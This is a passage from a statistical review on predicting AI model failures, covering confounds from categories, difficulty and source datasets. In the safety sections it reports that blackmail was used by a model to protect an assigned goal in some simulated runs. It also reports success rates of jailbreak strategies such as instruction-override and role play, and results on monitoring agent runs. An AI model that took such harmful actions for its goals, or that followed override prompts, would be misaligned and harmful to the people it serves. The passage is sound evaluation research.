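One remedy is to calculate each prompt's score without its own outcome. The encoder in scikit-learn's *Target Encoder's Internal Cross fitting* splits the training data into folds and scores each fold with averages from the others. *CatBoost* (Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues, 2017) puts the items in a random order and scores each one using only the items before it. With either method, the tester still has to check for the reversed ranking within categories described earlier.

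A cleaner remedy is to estimate the failure rate from other prompts in the same category. Running the same prompts again may not be enough, because if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the second run will have the same outcomes as the first.

The tester can also compute the signal from the failures of other models, as Shi and Assunção do for software issues, but the labels may still share errors. If one AI judge scores all the models and flags too many safe answers about weapons, it will raise both the signal and the measured failure rate for that category. Checking a sample of labels by hand in each category would reveal this.

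Human results are further removed from the models under test. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) uses the error rate of a nationwide cohort of examinees on each exam question. Of five signals that don't depend on any model, this error rate explained the most about the models' accuracy beyond what the other four explained. The length of the models' own answers predicted accuracy better, but it comes from the models under test.

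Signals that never use the failure labels are much safer. Sharma found that rescaling features on the full dataset changed the AUC by less than 0.001 on average. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found gains below 0.005 from this and similar preprocessing across 2,047 datasets. By analogy, computing a category's average semantic entropy on the test prompts should do little harm, as long as nobody picks the signal by how well it matches the failures.

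### When the categories encode difficulty

Even when a signal does not leak outcomes, the control sometimes already contains much of the same information. Benchmark authors often sort tasks into easy, medium and hard. In one agent benchmark analysed by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, the failure rates in these three tiers were 31.3%, 71.0% and 96.2%. The benchmark's authors assigned the tiers independently of the outcomes under test, so the tiers do not leak those outcomes. But a feature that predicts difficulty then has to add information beyond an expert's judgement of difficulty. Kazei sets a similar test with his expected-difficulty label.

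It is harder for a feature to add information beyond the categories when the categories come from past failures. Suppose half of the prompts fail 80% of the time and the rest fail 20% of the time, and a feature identifies the two halves perfectly. No predictor based on the prompt alone can do better than this feature, which has an AUC of 0.80. The analyst categorizes each prompt by whether the model failed in most of its earlier runs on it.

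| Earlier runs per prompt | Category-only AUC | Combined AUC | AUC increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.680 | 0.800 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.738 | 0.800 | 0.062 |
| 9 | 0.788 | 0.800 | 0.012 |

The feature is the same in every row. Its increment shrinks because the category becomes a better measurement of the same failure probability.

A feature that beats a difficulty control must contain information the difficulty label lacks, but that information may still be about difficulty, as in the agent dataset discussed earlier. In the first row, the feature has the same value in every run of a prompt, so its increment of 0.120 comes entirely from correcting a noisy measure of difficulty.

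Failing to beat the control is less conclusive than beating it. The feature in the last row is the best possible prompt-based predictor, yet its increment would count as negligible under an equivalence margin of ±0.02. It could still be very useful, because assigning a category requires nine earlier runs of the prompt, which a new prompt doesn't have. The analyst should therefore also report the increment over a grouping based on content, such as topic.

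Analysts can also build difficulty into the categories by accident. If someone reads the failures, notices many questions about dates and creates a category for them, they have used the outcomes to define the control. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) discusses this problem, known as double dipping, in which the same data is used to choose a question and to answer it. Choosing the categories in advance prevents this. If it is too late for that, an annotator who hasn't seen the outcomes can label a fresh set of prompts.

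### When the feature makes the category hard

Controlling for category can also remove a real effect. Suppose a model fails on 10% of short prompts and 50% of long ones, whatever the topic. Category A has 450 short prompts and 50 long ones, while category B has 50 short and 450 long. The failure rates are then 14% in A and 46% in B, entirely because of prompt length. The table compares length with the keyword proxy from the earlier example.

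| Feature | Feature-only AUC | Category-only AUC | Combined AUC | Gain from adding the feature to the category | Gain from adding the category to the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword proxy | 0.643 | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0 | 0.095 |
| Prompt length | 0.738 | 0.690 | 0.738 | 0.048 | 0 |

Length is the only thing that affects the failure rate here, but its AUC increment is only 0.048 because the topic label already separates most long prompts from short ones. If all prompts in A were short and all prompts in B were long, the increment would be zero. The same could happen with a topic's rarity in the training data. If a model does badly on medieval law because it was trained on few texts about it, a topic label will account for most of the effect of rarity.

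The last column helps separate the two cases. Once the model includes length, the category adds nothing, as we would expect if length explains why B is harder. The category still adds a lot when the model includes the keyword instead. This check fails when the feature and the category match perfectly, because then neither adds anything to the other.

In this example, the control shrinks the increment but doesn't bias the coefficient. Long prompts have nine times the odds of failure in both A and B, and the combined model estimates that ratio correctly. The coefficient becomes misleading when the category is a consequence of the feature. Suppose the software cuts off the end of long prompts because they exceed the model's input limit, and the tester groups the prompts into "cut off" and "complete". Length causes failure by causing the cut, so within each group length may have no connection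 with failure.

The cut is a mediator, a step between cause and effect. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) describes the error from adjusting for a mediator as over-control bias, and advises against adjusting for almost any variable that the cause can affect. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) uses causal diagrams to decide which variables belong in a regression.

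The data alone may not show which causal diagram is right. In an example from *DoWhy* (2021), an analyst mistakes a mediator for a confounder and controls for it. The estimated effect is zero with a narrow confidence interval, while the true effect is 10. Only outside knowledge or a randomised experiment could reveal the mistake.

The over-control argument is easy to abuse, since anyone whose feature turns out to be a category proxy can claim that the feature is what makes the category hard. For prompt length, an experiment can settle much of the dispute. The tester can shorten long prompts and lengthen short ones, keeping the topic and task the same, and run the model again. If the failure rate changes with length, length is a cause. The added text has to be relevant, because irrelevant padding could cause failures for reasons unrelated to length. Rarity is harder to manipulate without retraining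 the model, but the tester can compare rare and common facts within one topic.

### Predicting the difficulty of unseen categories

The best reply to the circularity objection is to use the signal to predict how hard a category is without using any outcomes from that category. A table of base rates can't do this, because it has no entry for a new category. Seo and colleagues argue that predictors that rely on shortcuts in the questions fail outside the dataset they come from, and this test would show whether a particular signal fails in that way.

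For each category in turn, the tester:

1. removes the category from the data
2. fits the relationship between the signal and the failure rate on the remaining categories
3. uses the removed category's signal to predict its failure rate
4. makes a second prediction from the overall base rate of the remaining categories
5. compares both predictions with the observed failure rate.

The following made-up example uses the average disagreement between several models as the signal and fits a straight line to the failure rates. If the rates were close to 0% or 100%, it would be better to fit the log-odds.

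| Category | Disagreement | Observed failure rate | Predicted from disagreement | Predicted from the other categories' base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.1 | 5% | 4.5% | 24% |
| Biology | 0.2 | 15% | 9.6% | 22% |
| History | 0.3 | 10% | 19.3% | 23% |
| Physics | 0.4 | 30% | 22.7% | 19% |
| Law | 0.5 | 25% | 32.8% | 20% |
| Algebra | 0.6 | 40% | 33.5% | 17% |

The average error is 6.1 percentage points with the signal and 13.0 without it, so disagreement contains information about the difficulty of categories left out of the fit. The comparison should use the size of the errors rather than a rank correlation, because even a useless signal could beat the base-rate predictions on rank correlation. Removing a hard category lowers the average of the rest, which puts the base-rate predictions in exactly the reverse order of the true rates.

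The main weakness is the small number of categories. The correlation between disagreement and failure rate is 0.91 here, and with six categories it has to reach 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. A researcher who tried 20 useless signals, unrelated to each other, would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one that passed. The observed rates are also noisy. With 20 prompts and a true failure rate of 30%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so even perfect predictions of the true rates would appear to have sizeable errors.

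The held-out category may also be too similar to the remaining ones for the test to be hard. Predicting errors on algebra questions is easier when geometry questions stay in the training data. If the claim is about new subjects, the tester should hold out all of mathematics at once.

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, ran a related test on 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 497 agents, then tried to predict it without running an agent. Their first finding supports the circularity objection. Giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced an AUC of 0.806, even though these averages can't rank tasks within a benchmark. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced 0.715, because knowing which agents are stronger also raises the AUC.

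They therefore standardised difficulty within each benchmark to remove differences between benchmarks. The table shows the Spearman correlation between predicted and estimated difficulty, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Features | Benchmark represented in training | Benchmark unseen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embeddings | 0.107 | 0.017 |
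| Token entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

A little over half of the combined correlation remains on unseen benchmarks, so the features do more than identify familiar benchmarks. The embeddings lose almost all of their correlation, which suggests that their signal was specific to the training benchmarks. Since the target is standardised, this experiment tests whether a signal can rank tasks inside a new benchmark. It doesn't test whether the signal can predict the new benchmark's overall difficulty, which a group-level signal would need to do.

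A group-level signal that passes this test could support decisions about whole categories, even for a new harm type. Difficulty estimates can also help allocate tokens. In replays with a fixed token budget, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues solved more tasks by choosing which tasks to attempt than by stopping runs that looked likely to fail. Bulut notes that difficulty signals also remain useful for deciding where to route problems.

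### Finding out which problem applies

The tester should look for leaked outcomes first, since a leak would distort every later result.

1. **Does the signal use the outcomes under test?** Shuffle the outcomes across the whole benchmark, recompute the signal from the shuffled outcomes and measure its AUC. Without a leak, the average over many shuffles should be about 0.5. In the coin-flip example it would stay at 0.875. If there is a leak, recompute the signal from other prompts, other models or out-of-fold data.
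2. **Does the signal vary within categories?** If it doesn't, ignore the AUC increment and treat each category as one data point. If it does, test the deviations from the category average with the combined model, and test the averages across categories.
3. **Where do the categories come from?** If they reflect expected difficulty or past failures, repeat the comparison with categories based on content. A feature that adds to topic but not to difficulty probably predicts which prompts are hard.
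4. **Could the feature be the cause of the difficulty?** Check how much the category adds to the feature as well as the reverse. If the category adds little, change the feature while keeping the topic fixed and run the model again.
5. **Will anyone use the signal on new categories?** If so, remove one category or family of categories at a time and compare the errors with those of the overall base rate. With only three or four categories, even a perfect result is weak evidence, and the tester will need more categories before making a general claim.

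## What controlled comparisons found in question answering, reasoning and coding agents

Researchers have compared error predictors with controls as coarse as the name of a benchmark and as fine as a single task that one model attempts many times. In most comparisons, the control alone ranked failures about as well as the predictor or better. The clearest exceptions involved upcoming refusals and one model's answers to trivia questions.

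### What the text of a question gives away

Seo and colleagues control for the effect of the question with a second classifier whose only input is the question text. They record which questions LLaMA-3-8B answers correctly, turn each question into an embedding with a small text encoder called sBERT, and train the classifier to predict LLaMA's success from that embedding. They call this classifier's AUC the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). sBERT has only 22.7 million parameters and can store few facts, so the AQE mostly reflects which kinds of question LLaMA tends to get wrong. They subtract the AQE from the AUC of a probe on LLaMA's own hidden states and treat the remainder as the model's awareness of what it knows.

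Over six datasets, the AQE ranged from 0.67 to 0.83. The highest value was for ParaRel, a set of factual prompts in 31 domains, where the probe scored 0.888 and the question text alone scored 0.826. The question text therefore gave about 84% of the probe's advantage over chance without using LLaMA. Some of the question-only score comes from faulty labels. For a ParaRel prompt about Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, the only accepted answer is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. Many correct answers about people's fields of work are therefore marked wrong, and a classifier can learn to flag the whole domain.

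When the test prompts came from domains absent from the training data, the AQE fell to 0.576 and the probe to 0.703. The margin between them doubled, from 0.062 to 0.128. Seo and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe draws more on LLaMA's knowledge once the shortcuts stop working. But both AUCs fell, and the margin grew only because the control got worse faster than the probe. On Explain, a dataset of questions that call for a descriptive answer, the margin went the other way and shrank from 0.153 to 0.067. (The published margins for two other datasets, Mintaka and HotpotQA, don't match the AQE values given elsewhere in the paper, so they are hard to interpret.)

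A much simpler score beat the probe on the unfamiliar ParaRel domains. The researchers told LLaMA to answer in one word and averaged the highest probabilities it gave to candidates for the first token. This score had an AUC of 0.692 on familiar domains and 0.731 on unfamiliar ones. A single number can encode little about the topic, which may be why the AUC didn't drop when the domain changed. Without the one-word instruction, the same kind of score fell from 0.710 on familiar domains to 0.595 on unfamiliar ones.

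Kazei uses a graded series of prompt-based classifiers instead of one text encoder. His benchmark, ConfabQA, contains the 784 questions described earlier, which cover well-known facts, obscure facts and recent events. The table gives each classifier's accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B. The middle column covers all questions, and the right-hand column covers only those that Qwen failed to answer correctly. For these, the classifier must tell refusals from confabulations, his term for confident wrong answers.

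| Information available to the classifier | Correct or not | Refusal or confabulation |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the most common label) | 70.0% | 73.2% |
| Words of the question | 76.7% | 82.0% |
| Simple text features, such as length and year | 77.3% | 80.3% |
| Text features and domain | 77.9% | 80.5% |
| Text features, domain and expected difficulty | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Hidden state before the answer | 82.4% | 89.4% |

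In predicting correctness, a probe on the hidden state beat always guessing the most common label by 12.4 percentage points, but a classifier without access to the hidden state achieved 10.0 points of that gain. On the 153 obscure questions, which all have the same expected difficulty, the best text classifier was 2.5 points more accurate than the probe, but with so few questions that difference could easily be due to chance.

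### Detecting a refusal and detecting an error

The probe did much better at telling refusals from confabulations, beating the best prompt-based classifier by 7.4 points. All 147 of Qwen's refusals concerned events after its training cutoff, so part of the probe's accuracy could have come from recognising recent events. When Kazei repeated the comparison using only questions about post-cutoff events, the margin rose to 9.6 points, which is good evidence that the probe detects more than whether an event is recent.

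The margin over all failed questions was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B but 2.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B, which was less than the variation between folds. Llama refused 475 of the 487 recent-event questions it failed, leaving twelve confabulations in that category.

To find out what the Qwen probe responds to, Kazei converted the probe's weights into scores for the tokens in the model's vocabulary. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of the word "as". Qwen's refusals nearly always open with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so the probe detects that the model is about to write such an opening. A developer could use the probe to anticipate refusals, but it provides little evidence about whether the hidden state marks a wrong answer as wrong.

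The contrast between refusal and correctness also depends on which model grades the answers. In the main analysis, Qwen3-1.7B graded its own. When Kazei instead used labels from a Gemini model with web search, the margin over a baseline using the question's words fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points for refusal and rose from 6.0 to 9.8 for correctness. This baseline is weaker than the full ladder, so these figures aren't comparable with the 2.4 points in the table. They do suggest that, even for Qwen, it would be too strong to conclude that only refusal is readable.

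The correctness probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best prompt-based classifier by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, two public sets of trivia questions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the margins were 4.4 and 9.6. Model size doesn't explain the gap, because Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B and its margin on PopQA was only 5.8. Refusals aren't the main reason either. Llama refused 62.9% of the PopQA questions, and the probe's target counts a refusal as a failure, but the margins without refusals were still 20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA.

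Kazei's best guess is that Llama's training made the difference, because Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. His data can't separate this from other differences between the model families. He also says a general text classifier could probably extract at least as much as his hand-made text features do. A stricter control would use the hidden state of a different language model. If that predicted Llama's errors just as well, the signal would reflect how obscure the question is rather than what Llama in particular knows.

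Kazei's single-author preprint covers models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Its cross-validation can also put questions from the same template in both training and test data. This could help the text classifiers as much as the probe, but Kazei did not check this with grouped folds.

### Predictors that ignore the attempt

Another way to judge a published AUC is to compare it with that of a deliberately uninformed score on the same kind of data. Krsteski and Meyer score each attempt by the agent's estimated ability minus the task's estimated difficulty. The AUC is 0.937 when each task has its own difficulty, fitted to the observed outcomes. It is 0.806 when each task is given its benchmark's mean difficulty, and 0.715 when all tasks share a single difficulty. Knowing only which benchmark a task belongs to therefore provides about 41% of the AUC gain from knowing each task's difficulty.

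In the paper, the benchmark mean has an accuracy of 0.000 on pairs of tasks from the same benchmark. This is below chance only because the mean predicts the same value for both tasks and the measure counts ties as errors. A predictor that combined all the paper's features ordered about 68% of these pairs correctly when its training data included other tasks from the benchmark, and about 60% when the benchmark was new. The second figure varied a lot between benchmarks.

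The results of other attempts at the same item predict success far better than the item's benchmark does. Bulut took 192,315 public solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems and scored each solution by the success of the other attempts at its problem. These scores predicted success with an AUC of 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. On 64 difficult science questions with 256 attempts each by a Llama model, the same method reached an AUC of 0.917. Both results fall within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut gives for published probes on reasoning models, although the method doesn't use the reasoning itself.

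Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the same with software agents. They studied 80,036 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, using three Llama 3 models. The failure rate of the same model's other runs on the same task predicted whether a run would fail with an AUC of 0.945. A classifier that used only the text of the software issue and the name of the code repository reached 0.598. Much of what makes these tasks hard is evidently difficult to extract from their descriptions, at least with this classifier's word-count features.

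Expert labels can close much of that gap. LiveClawBench, an agent benchmark with ten domains, has difficulty tiers assigned by its authors. Tier and domain together gave an AUC of 0.826 over the runs of 17 models. Model identity gave only 0.568, and combining everything gave 0.845.

### The first tokens of a reasoning trace

Bulut's test of the first 512 tokens is the most direct use of the combined model on reasoning. Two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, attempted problems from the MATH benchmark with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. Bulut fixed the features, regression and success criterion in advance and evaluated the 17 test problems once.

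For the main outcome, eventual success, the baseline of problem features and model identity had an AUC of 0.83. Adding summaries of the early tokens raised it to 0.85, an increase of 0.026 with a 95% interval from −0.054 to +0.167. With only 33 attempts, the test can't rule out either a slight loss or a very useful gain. For Gemma, the baseline already ranked all 16 attempts perfectly, so the summaries could not improve it. For Ministral, the AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.76, but 17 attempts are too few to conclude anything.

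Bulut's analysis of public data is more informative. It uses 256 attempts by the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems. He rebuilt Joey David's 2025 probe, which predicts success from the hidden states of the first four generated tokens. David reported an AUC of 0.84, and Bulut's version reached 0.849 on eight attempts per problem.

He then compared attempts at the same problem. Only 22 problems had enough successes and failures for this, and on them the probe's average AUC was 0.496, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.527. The two figures come from different sets of attempts, but the 22 problems contain 94% of all failures, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain the drop. The probe had learned which problems were hard, but it was a weaker guide to difficulty than the success rate of a problem's other 255 attempts, which gave an AUC of 0.981 on the pooled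 set.

The pooled AUC also fell as the model wrote more, to 0.586 after 16 tokens and about 0.55 after 32. If the probe were tracking the progress of the attempt, one would expect the AUC to rise. Bulut's explanation is that the earliest hidden states still carry information about the prompt, which fades as the model generates text.

Bulut also subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained a new probe on the remainder, to look for a signal that pooled training had missed. The probe's average AUC within problems was 0.490 after four tokens and 0.556 after 32. The average was low because the signal varied by problem. When Bulut trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, three had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.92 after four tokens, but most of the others showed no signal. In two of those three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because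 the model had skipped its reasoning and answered immediately.

The start of an attempt can reveal a failure, but in these data it did so for a rare kind. The three problems account for 84 of the 2,178 failures. Bulut did these last checks after seeing the main results and labels them as such. The paper is another single-author preprint, and he ran the attempts through a compressed version of the model, which may have weakened some signals.

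### Whether an agent's run is going wrong

An agent's run gives a monitor more information than four tokens do. It can last dozens of turns, each with an action by the agent and a response from its environment, and errors may accumulate visibly. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure from features such as message lengths, error messages, repetition and the range of tools used. The table shows their results for SWE-agent, and its last column compares only runs by the same model on the same task.

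| Turns observed | Runs still going | Pooled AUC | Within-task AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Information about the run appears only late. After 20 turns, more than half of the runs have ended, so part of the rise may reflect which runs are left. The researchers count turns rather than fractions of a run because a run's length isn't known until it ends. If a monitor received the first quarter of each run, the size of its input would reveal the run's final length.

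In a second collection, 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B with a different agent program, the within-task AUC did not rise. It stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from the second turn to the twentieth, while the pooled AUC was about 0.66 to 0.67. Using the same eight features for SWE-agent changed its results by at most 0.035, so the choice of features probably doesn't explain the difference. Signals tended to be stronger for weaker agents. This may be because weaker agents fail in more visible ways, but the two collections also differ in their tasks and agent programs.

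The agent result described earlier also comes from LiveClawBench. The task's history alone gave a pooled AUC of 0.894, and adding features of the current run raised it to 0.923. Those features alone gave a pooled AUC of 0.726 but only 0.587 within tasks, even though they covered the whole run.

Shi and Assunção obtained a tighter result for software issues. Once the baseline included the issue's difficulty for other models and the identity of the language model, the gain in pooled AUC from adding information about the current run was equivalent to zero within ±0.02. The gain on LiveClawBench was larger, at 0.029, probably because the baseline there used a rougher estimate of difficulty, which left more room for improvement.

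How accurate a monitor must be depends on how much is lost when it stops a run that would have succeeded. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also simulated monitors of varying accuracy in their token-budget replays. Stopping runs after five turns increased the number of solved tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors they tested, which included published systems and hidden-state probes, scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Their probe test on one of the models could reliably detect only AUCs above 0.554, so it can't rule out a weak signal, but a signal that weak would be far below the level at which early stopping helped.

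### When pooling hides a relation

Pooling made the predictors in these studies look better than they were, but it can also make a predictor look worse, as with the masked feature in the two-category example. *Adversarial Concept Search* found that the geometry of hidden states was related to accuracy on groups of tasks within each language, but pooling the languages hid this relation. This can happen when languages differ in their typical accuracy and geometry for reasons other than the relation between the two.

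Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study by Mehtiyev and Assunção of 9,374 runs by coding agents. Within a single agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones. Across different agents on the same task, the relation often reversed, possibly because a capable agent may work longer and solve the task while a weak one gives up early. Whether length is a sign of failure therefore depends on whether the analyst holds the agent or the task fixed, and a single coefficient for pooled runs would mix the two relations.

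### How strict the controls are

The studies reach different conclusions partly because their controls leave different things free to vary.

| Held fixed or included in the baseline | Example | What can still produce a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Krsteski and Meyer | Differences between tasks in the same benchmark |
| Topic or difficulty label | Kazei | Differences between questions with the same label |
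| Question text | Seo and colleagues | Anything about the question that the text classifier misses, and anything about the model |
| Item, but not the model | Mehtiyev and Assunção | Differences between models and between attempts |
| Item and model | Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | Differences between attempts by one model |

The text of a question is in principle a stricter control than its topic, because the topic can be inferred from the text, but a classifier has to learn to do this from limited data. In Kazei's ladder, the words of the question gave 76.7% for correctness, and adding labels to simple text features gave 80.0%. An annotator's label can add knowledge about the world, such as how famous a film is, that a classifier can't learn from a few hundred questions. The baseline should therefore include both the text and the labels when both are available.

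Comparing attempts at the same item avoids this problem because it doesn't require a model of difficulty. Every property of the prompt, known or unknown, is the same for all attempts. This method does require sampling several attempts per item. Researchers need to control separately for model identity only when the data come from several models, as in Krsteski and Meyer's study.

### Why results on items don't carry over to broad categories

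A harm type or school subject contains many different prompts, and a score can be useful for ranking them even if it can't distinguish between two attempts at the same prompt. For example, all 128 problems in Bulut's study come from mathematics. The probe's within-category AUC is 0.849 if mathematics is the category, which would look excellent, but 0.496 if each problem is its own category. Both figures are correct. Together they show that the probe can help choose which mathematics problems to check, but not which of several attempts at one problem to keep.

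The null results for single items are therefore no reason to expect a score to fail within a category such as fraud, where most safety benchmarks have many prompts and few responses to each. Positive results for single items don't guarantee success there either. For instance, failed attempts might be longer than successful attempts at the same prompt, while the easiest prompts in the category call for the longest answers. Length would then predict errors within each prompt but could be useless, or even misleading, across the category.

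The size of the confound also differs between datasets. Failure rates vary much less across hazard categories than across tasks for coding agents, so the hazard label in the MLCommons data gave an AUC of only about 0.67 for plain requests and 0.55 for jailbreaks. A predictor would need more than the hazard label to reach a pooled AUC of 0.85 on those prompts, whereas on the SWE-agent runs it could reach 0.85 just from knowing the model and the task.

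## Using and reporting the comparison in safety evaluations

In a safety evaluation, a model can err by complying with a harmful request, refusing a harmless one or, if it works as a safety classifier or judge, giving the wrong verdict. Analysts should test an error predictor on each kind of error separately, because the same feature can be related to them in opposite ways. For example, a higher probability of refusal means an error is less likely on harmful requests but more likely on harmless ones. Pooling the two kinds of request can hide both effects.

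A model can respond safely to a harmful prompt, so the prompt's label doesn't show whether the model failed. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models. The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but an AI judge found only 3.66% of the responses harmful. An analyst who used the malicious label as the record of failure would be testing how well a feature detects malicious prompts, not how well it predicts failures. Failures also depended on the model. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven. The rate of harmful responses ranged from 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B, so the baseline for pooled data would again need to include the model's identity.

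Some runs end in neither failure nor success. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in a simulated mailbox where it could protect an assigned goal only through a harmful action, such as blackmail. The model took the harmful action in 2.8% of runs, but in 84% it neither took that action nor refused. If an analyst counts those runs as successes, a score can look good just because it separates out runs in which the model never reaches the decision. Those runs are better reported as a separate outcome.

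### Harm types, templates and source datasets

Failure rates can differ more between attack techniques than between harm types, as with the rewritten Chinese queries discussed earlier. Van Doren and Ford included the harm scenario and the attack strategy in their random-intercept model of responses to 726 adversarial prompts. The estimated probability of a harmful rating ranged from 14.4% for illegal activities to 24.4% for disinformation. Across the six named attack strategies, it ranged from 4.7%, for telling the model to ignore its instructions, to 28.5%, for role play.

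The prompts differed even more. Their random intercepts had a standard deviation of 1.92 on the log-odds scale, so a prompt one standard deviation above average has about seven times the odds of an average prompt with the same scenario and strategy. That leaves a lot of variation within categories for a feature to explain. The study doesn't test predictions on held-out prompts, but evaluators can use its model to check a new feature. If the feature separates risky prompts from safe ones within a scenario, adding it should shrink the spread of the prompt intercepts.

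The response format can also act as a category. Jaipersaud and Creager presented the same 94 conflicts in several formats. The probability of the harmful option was 37.5% when the model picked one of two labels, 47.8% when it described its next step in words and 73.8% when it had to call a tool. In a dataset that mixes these formats, a predictor could improve considerably just by recognising the format.

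The source dataset is often the strongest clue to a prompt's label. In the test set of Mishra and colleagues, every AdvBench prompt is labeled malicious and every Chatbot Arena prompt is labeled benign, while the other two sources contain both labels. Ranking the 1,000 test prompts by source alone gives an AUC of about 0.78 for the prompt label. The malicious label also marks a harmful instruction in AdvBench but an attempt to override the system's instructions in the two mixed sources.

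Some studies take all their harmful prompts from one dataset and all their harmless ones from another. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on hidden states using such data and reached more than 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. In this design, the source determines the label, so the category-only AUC is 1, w is 0 and no feature can have a positive increment. The test therefore can't show whether a probe detects harm or only recognizes which dataset a prompt came from.

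The probes performed poorly on new datasets. Those trained on harmful prompts from ForbiddenQuestions flagged at most 7.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench for any of the seven models tested. The probe for Llama 3.1 70B flagged 0.5% of the HarmBench prompts and 5.4% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, which was also unfamiliar. A badly placed threshold alone wouldn't make a detector flag harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. Probes trained on harmful prompts from BeaverTails did somewhat better, flagging 10.5% to 30.5% of HarmBench, but they also flagged 12.4% to 20.8% of Dolly.

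Wang and colleagues then tested what the probes had learned. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that a request for instructions to make a bomb became one about bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these rewritten prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the share rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned how the harmful datasets phrase their requests. They also wrongly flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

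A source can leak labels through something as trivial as image size. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, audited six benchmarks in which a model must judge whether a request is safe in the situation that an image shows. For example, asking for camera settings to photograph trains is fine from above a rail yard but dangerous on the track. In the chat part of MSSBench, the unsafe images tend to be larger. Classifying every image with a side longer than 640 pixels as unsafe was right 82.3% of the time, matching or beating six of seven commercial models. On a corrected subset, the accuracy of this rule fell to chance.

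The same audit contains a safety example of a masked feature. Five of the benchmarks match each unsafe scene with a safe one. If each pair is treated as a category, a model's within-category AUC is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. For a typical model, this was 3.4 to 7.3 percentage points above the pooled AUC, depending on the benchmark. A model may rate all bonfire scenes as riskier than all kitchen scenes, which hides some of its ability to tell a dangerous bonfire from a safe one in the pooled AUC. On VSCBench, Barrios and Barrios adjusted each score using unlabelled scenes from the same situation. This raised the pooled AUC by 0.069 more than the same adjustment with artificial situations.

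### Conversation length and attack success

*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) tries to predict whether multi-turn jailbreaks will succeed. An attacking model had up to eight turns to draw a harmful answer from one of four target models, and 69.6% of the 7,525 attacks succeeded. The researchers turned each message into a vector and measured the conversation's path through the vector space, including its length and directness. Classifiers trained on these measurements reached an AUC of 0.991.

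Nearly all of this came from the number of turns. A successful attack stops after 3.3 turns on average, while a failed one runs for all eight. Removing the turn count from the inputs changed nothing, because the path gets longer with every turn and the classifiers used its length instead. Removing a confound from the features is therefore not enough to control for it.

To control for length, the researchers kept only conversations that reached six turns and cut each one to its first six. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They recommend reporting results with and without such a control and treating the difference as a measure of the confound.

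This control also changed which attacks were in the data. The published counts imply that it kept almost all of the failed attacks but only about 640 of some 5,240 successful ones. A rule that predicts success for every conversation shorter than six turns would have an AUC of about 0.94 on those counts, but a monitor could not use it during the conversation. The remaining signal concerns attacks that succeed late. This limits the most promising result, that the classifier still did better than chance after only two turns. A monitor at turn two would mostly see attacks that are about to succeed, which the test excluded.

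The classifiers pooled the four target models and the types of harmful objective, so some of the remaining 0.65 to 0.70 could come from differences between models or between objective types. A combined model with both target model and objective type in its baseline would show how much.

### Category labels and hidden failures on AIRBench

Broadwater and Broadwater come closest to the three-model comparison. They found a ratio of 2.54 for Qwen, and an appendix helps to show whether it comes from risky prompts or only from risky topics. The appendix compares a ranking based only on the benchmark's metadata, such as category, subcategory, intent and source, with one based on all the information the researchers had. Its table gives the number of hidden failures in each ranking's top tenth and the lift, which is that number divided by the number expected by chance.

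| Information used | Qwen, top 493 prompts | Lift | Gemma, top 561 prompts | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 79 expected | 1.00 | 21 expected | 1.00 |
| Metadata | 99 | 1.25 | 32 | 1.50 |
| Text features and embeddings | 201 | 2.54 | 40 | 1.87 |
| All of these and a graph of similar prompts | 198 | 2.50 | 44 | 2.06 |

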